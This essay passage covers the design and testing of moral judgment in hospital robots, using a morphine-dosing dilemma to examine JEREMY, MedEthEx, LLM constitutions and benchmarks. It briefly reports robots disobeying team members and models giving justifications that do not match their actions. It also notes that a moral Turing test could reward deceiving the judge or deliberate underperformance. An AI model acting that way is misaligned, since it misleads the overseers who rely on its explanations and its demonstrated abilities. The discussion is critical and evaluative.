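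The prediction is also about what people perceive, which creates a problem for designers. A robot that speaks fluently will seem to have a moral vocabulary and to communicate, and people will probably assume that it has norms too. They could start treating it as a moral agent on its first evening, before anyone has checked what it does when two norms conflict.

### Programming a theory

The most direct way to build moral judgment is to choose an ethical theory and program it. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds the products for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total.

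Suppose another dose of morphine is somewhat likely to bring great relief, and waiting is very likely to bring great suffering. Giving the dose scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and waiting scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, so JEREMY recommends the dose. But JEREMY accepts only one estimate per action for the patient, so a small risk that the dose will stop their breathing can't be entered separately. Even if it could, death could be rated no lower than −2, the same as a night of severe pain.

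Anderson and colleagues object more generally that the theory can permit violating one person's rights to benefit others. An agent that calculated total pleasure perfectly might kill one person to save five.

An engineer could avoid the arithmetic by giving the robot a list of forbidden actions. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, follows this idea through a series of repairs:

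1. The robot checks each action against the list and refrains if the action is on it. But then it may do nothing, and doing nothing can also be wrong.
2. The engineer adds inaction to the list, and the robot picks the best action that is still permitted. But sometimes every option is on the list.
3. In that case, the robot picks the option that is most useful by its own measure. But that measure may not reflect how wrong each option is.
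4. The engineer adds moral values to the measure. Now somebody has to decide how to combine them with ordinary costs, or the robot may leave a badly wounded person lying there and call for help because carrying them would use too much energy.

Scheutz concludes that small fixes aren't enough and that a robot has to represent norms and values explicitly and reason with them. Even then, the fourth problem remains, because the robot still needs a way to weigh a patient's pain against everything else.

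### Learning from people

Malle and Scheutz think nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn them. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle describes two ways children learn norms. They notice what people usually do and how strongly others react to exceptions, which helps them tell strict rules from habits. People also teach them norms directly, including norms for situations they have never been in.

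A robot can't easily spend years growing up in a family, so Malle suggests showing it films and television while people help it categorise what it sees. Hospital dramas would be a poor guide to how a ward works, though, because the doctors in them break rules for the sake of the story and often turn out to be right. A robot that learned from them might conclude that good nurses ignore the rule about approval.

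Malle argues more convincingly that a robot with a limited role needs far fewer norms. One that looks after the elderly doesn't have to know how to behave in a kindergarten. But Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that there was still no solid computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

A narrower method is to train a program on cases that people have already judged. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a program that advises on several kinds of dilemma in medical institutions. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose weighted links represent how strongly one factor affects another, and its developers trained it on clinical cases. The cases didn't supply all of the ethics, because the developers still had to choose the factors. They also found it difficult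 to turn doing good, avoiding harm and respecting a patient's choices into inputs for a computer.

The program may pick up the doctors' bad habits along with their good judgment. Cases about human nurses may also mislead a robot, because people sometimes apply different norms to robots and, in Ho's view, some reasons for acting belong only to humans.

### The morphine case in scored duties

MedEthEx, the program that advises doctors on weighing duties, is a hybrid. Anderson and colleagues took its duties from a theory of medical ethics, and the program learned from cases how to decide when those duties conflict. It was a prototype for a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

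Each action gets a score for three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. A score of −2 is a serious violation of the duty, 0 means that the action neither satisfies nor violates it, and +2 satisfies it as fully as possible. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. The first action is preferable if the three differences meet all the conditions in at least one row of this table:

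| Rule | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | 3 or more |
| B | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| C | 1 or more | any | −2 or more |
| D | any | 3 or more | −2 or more |

The program derived these rules from four cases and the same four with the actions swapped. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2, while trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. The differences are −4, −4 and 3, so rule A applies and the doctor should accept. In another case, a man refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Under rule C, trying again is preferable.

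This type of dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores, and the rules give one answer for each. The doctor should accept every fully autonomous refusal. The doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The morphine case is different because the patient is asking for treatment, so the scores below are illustrations that apply the MedEthEx scale to a dilemma it never covered. Anderson and colleagues count pain among the things that can make a decision less than fully autonomous, so giving another dose when the patient pleads for it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Waiting for the doctor scores −1. Each pair lists the score for giving the dose first and the score for waiting second.

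| Situation | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Differences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is safe and would help somewhat | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | 0, 2, 2 | Give (rule B) |
| The same, but the dose would probably do some harm | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −2, 2, 2 | Wait (rule C) |
| The dose would probably do some harm, but would help a great deal | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | +1 / −1 | −2, 4, 2 | Both (give by rule D, wait by rule C) |
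| The dose would probably do severe harm and help somewhat | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −4, 2, 2 | Wait (rule C) |
| The same, but the patient chose this dose earlier with a clear mind | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | +2 / −1 | −4, 2, 3 | Give (rule A) |

We can check whether waiting is preferable by reversing the signs of the differences. In the second row they become 2, −2 and −2, which satisfies rule C.

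The first and second rows differ only in their scores for harm, but their verdicts are opposite. A robot would have to estimate those scores itself, perhaps from the patient's breathing, whereas MedEthEx asked a human for the facts. An error of one level in the robot's estimate could change whether the patient gets the drug.

In the third row, each action comes out as preferable to the other. This can't happen in the dilemma MedEthEx learned from, where avoiding harm and doing good never favour opposite actions. So the program never learned which matters more when they conflict, as they often do with morphine. It might recommend whichever action it tested first.

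The last row is worse because the verdict is clear, and one more point for autonomy makes the robot give a dose that will probably do severe harm. Rule A is reasonable for refusals, since competent adults have the final say over what others do to their bodies. But their right to refuse a treatment doesn't include a right to any treatment they ask for.

Anderson and colleagues designed the method so that its rules can be revised. When a new case shows that a rule is wrong, experts can add the case and the program adjusts the rule. The designer could also add a duty to obtain approval, which the three scores leave out. In *GENETH*, Anderson describes a general version of the method in which each ethically relevant feature of an action brings a duty to minimise or maximise it. The program can still learn only where experts agree on the right answer, and they may well disagree about what to do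 when the drug is risky, the pain is terrible and the doctor can't be reached.

### Robots run by language models

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, somewhat as Malle proposed that robots learn from film. A robot that uses one can respond to requests its designers never thought of. It learns its norms from what people have written, and it also picks up many of their mistakes.

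One way to control such a robot is to give it a constitution, a set of written rules that the model refers to. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to generate these rules automatically and introduces ASIMOV, a large set of test questions about robot safety. It also describes how to amend the rules automatically, for example by looking for altered situations in which a rule would go wrong and then revising it. Amendment tends to make the rules more general and can bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's intended answers, whether people or machines wrote the original rules.

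General rules cover more situations but often settle less in each one. Isaac Asimov's first law, for example, forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. In the morphine case, either choice may break the law, and it provides no way to decide which harm is worse. A rule such as "If you can't reach the doctor, call the ward sister, then the switchboard" is far less general but would help the patient more.

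A robot also has to recognise when to refuse a request. Scheutz describes work on making DIARC, the robot architecture that Jackson and Williams modified, detect forbidden actions and states before the robot acts. This is difficult because a result that looks innocent can still violate a norm, as when a robot moves a chair that a patient is about to sit on.

In experiments with teams of humans and robots, Scheutz and a colleague found that people accepted a robot's disobedience if the robot acted for the sake of the team's goal and justified doing so. A patient in agony may be less forgiving of a robot that refuses a request, because the refusal goes against what the patient wants most.

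In 2020, Formosa and Ryan thought that general-purpose moral machines were still a distant prospect. That now looks too cautious about conversation, since language models can discuss almost any moral problem. But a general-purpose machine in Formosa and Ryan's sense must also take in its surroundings and act on its own judgment. A robot that speaks well about dignity might still park itself between a dying woman and her daughter. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) mostly defends language models, but it cites a finding by Rezaei and colleagues that skill with moral language did not carry over to understanding norms that depend on the physical and social setting.

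### Testing the robot's judgment

#### Rewording

The robot's verdict shouldn't depend on how someone phrases a request. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested how stable language models' verdicts are, using 129,156 judgments from four models on everyday moral conflicts. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5% of verdicts. This is little more than noise, because 4–13% of verdicts changed even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the same events from another point of view reversed 24.3%. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

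Some of these reversals may be reasonable. A complaint from one party to a quarrel is weaker evidence than a neutral report, and a careful human would also treat it differently. The reversals are harder to justify if the robot can measure the facts itself. To test this, the hospital could describe the same night in the words of the patient, the daughter and the nurse, and give the robot identical sensor readings each time. It should first repeat each version several times to find out how often the robot's answer changes when the input stays the same.

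Consistency alone is little evidence of good moral judgment, since a robot that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures consistency and validity separately. Its consistency test reverses the order of the options in 1,267 scenarios. Its validity tests include checking whether a model sides with the narrator in 1,391 posts asking for advice, and whether it finds the right moral in 709 fables and their rewritten versions. According to the paper's title, training models with rewards they give their own moral arguments makes them "decisive but pliable". At the bedside, such a robot might give the doctor a firm answer, then give an equally firm but different answer to a patient who pleaded with it.

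#### Cases it hasn't seen

Test cases often do part of the work for the robot by mentioning only what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for this, and for checking verdicts while ignoring the reasoning behind them. They assess whether a model can:

- identify the morally relevant features of a case
- weigh how important each one is
- connect the features to moral reasons
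- reach a coherent judgment
- notice when information is missing

Other researchers are more optimistic about the models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) presents 1,000 generated cases from four areas of social life, with morally irrelevant details added. These additions affected the format and level of detail of the models' answers more than their moral content. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* compares checklists that people and leading models wrote for judging a moral analysis. The models' checklists covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones.

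These results suggest that language models can identify most of the moral considerations in a case. But if a nurse's checklist for the morphine case had 20 considerations, a model with that coverage would leave out two or three, possibly including the fact that the patient already had a dose at midnight. Listing considerations is also easier than deciding between them.

A hospital should keep some test cases secret from the manufacturer, so that nobody can tune the robot to pass them. It should also hide the important fact among things a robot would hear and see on a real ward, such as a television, a visitor's gossip and an alarm from the next bed.

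#### Reasons that match the decision

A robot's explanation may sound good but have little to do with why it acted. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral language of 13 AI models on a six-stage scale of moral development, in which the top two stages appeal to general principles. Nearly all the models' answers fell into those two stages, regardless of model size or question wording, although people mostly reason at lower stages. Some models gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models pick up the style of mature moral reasoning in training, though it presents this as an inference from correlations.

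An elevated style might only make the robot tiresome, but a mismatch between its explanations and its behavior would mislead anyone who used the explanations to predict what it would do next. To test for a mismatch, the hospital can change the fact that the robot cites. If the robot says it withheld a dose because the patient was breathing slowly, it should reconsider when the breathing is normal and everything else is the same. If it still withholds the dose and gives a new reason, the first explanation wasn't the real one. The hospital should also change facts the robot didn't mention, such as whether the patient has been polite to it, to see whether they affect its decision.

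#### Handing over to a human

A robot can ask for help too rarely, deciding a case it should have referred to a nurse, or so often that the nurse stops coming. A test that counts only the first mistake will favour a robot that refers every case. Anderson and colleagues wanted their adviser to return cases to the human user when experts disagree. Kilov and colleagues' test covers another good reason to ask, which is that information is missing.

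The hospital also has to test cases in which no human answers, since those are the ones that called for moral judgment. It will need many trials because failures may be rare. If the robot makes no serious mistake in 20 staged cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a serious mistake. Both figures assume that the staged cases resemble real ones.

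#### What it does to the people around it

A robot can pass all these tests and still weaken the ward's norms or the nurses' judgment. It may also teach patients that pleading works. Testers could check for this by having an actor ask for the same dose ten times, more desperately each time but with no new symptoms. More distress can be evidence of more pain, so the robot may rightly measure the pain again or call for help sooner, but it shouldn't become more willing to give a dangerous dose.

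### Passing for human

A seemingly simpler test is the moral Turing test, in which a judge discusses moral questions with a human and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing a behavioural test of this name is enough to show that an AI acts morally. On that view, a machine that fails might still act morally.

Critics reply that imitation is the wrong thing to test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving answers that sound right but rest on poor reasoning. The test could also reward a machine for doing worse than it can. For example, a robot that notices a change in a patient's breathing within a second might have to pretend to be slower to pass as a human nurse.

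Language models make passing such a test even weaker evidence, because they learn from human writing and nearly all can produce high-minded moral talk. The judge also learns only how the machine talks. Sounding like a thoughtful nurse in a conversation about morphine doesn't show what a robot will do when it is operating the pump and its connection is down.

The critics recommend verification instead, which means designing the robot so that people can inspect how it reasons and reliably predict from this how it will act. In MedEthEx, for example, each of the three differences is a whole number from −4 to 4, so anyone can check all 729 combinations against the four rules. In 151 of them, about a fifth, the rules make each action preferable to the other. None of these belongs to the dilemma that MedEthEx learned from, but an engineer who wanted to reuse its rules for morphine would find the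 contradictions in seconds, before the robot met a patient.

Nobody can list everything people might say to a language model and check each answer in this way. A designer could have the language model talk to the patient and estimate the scores, then use a short set of rules that people have checked to determine whether the pump may open. The estimates could still be wrong, so the hospital would have to test them separately, and the pump would still need its maximum dose limit.
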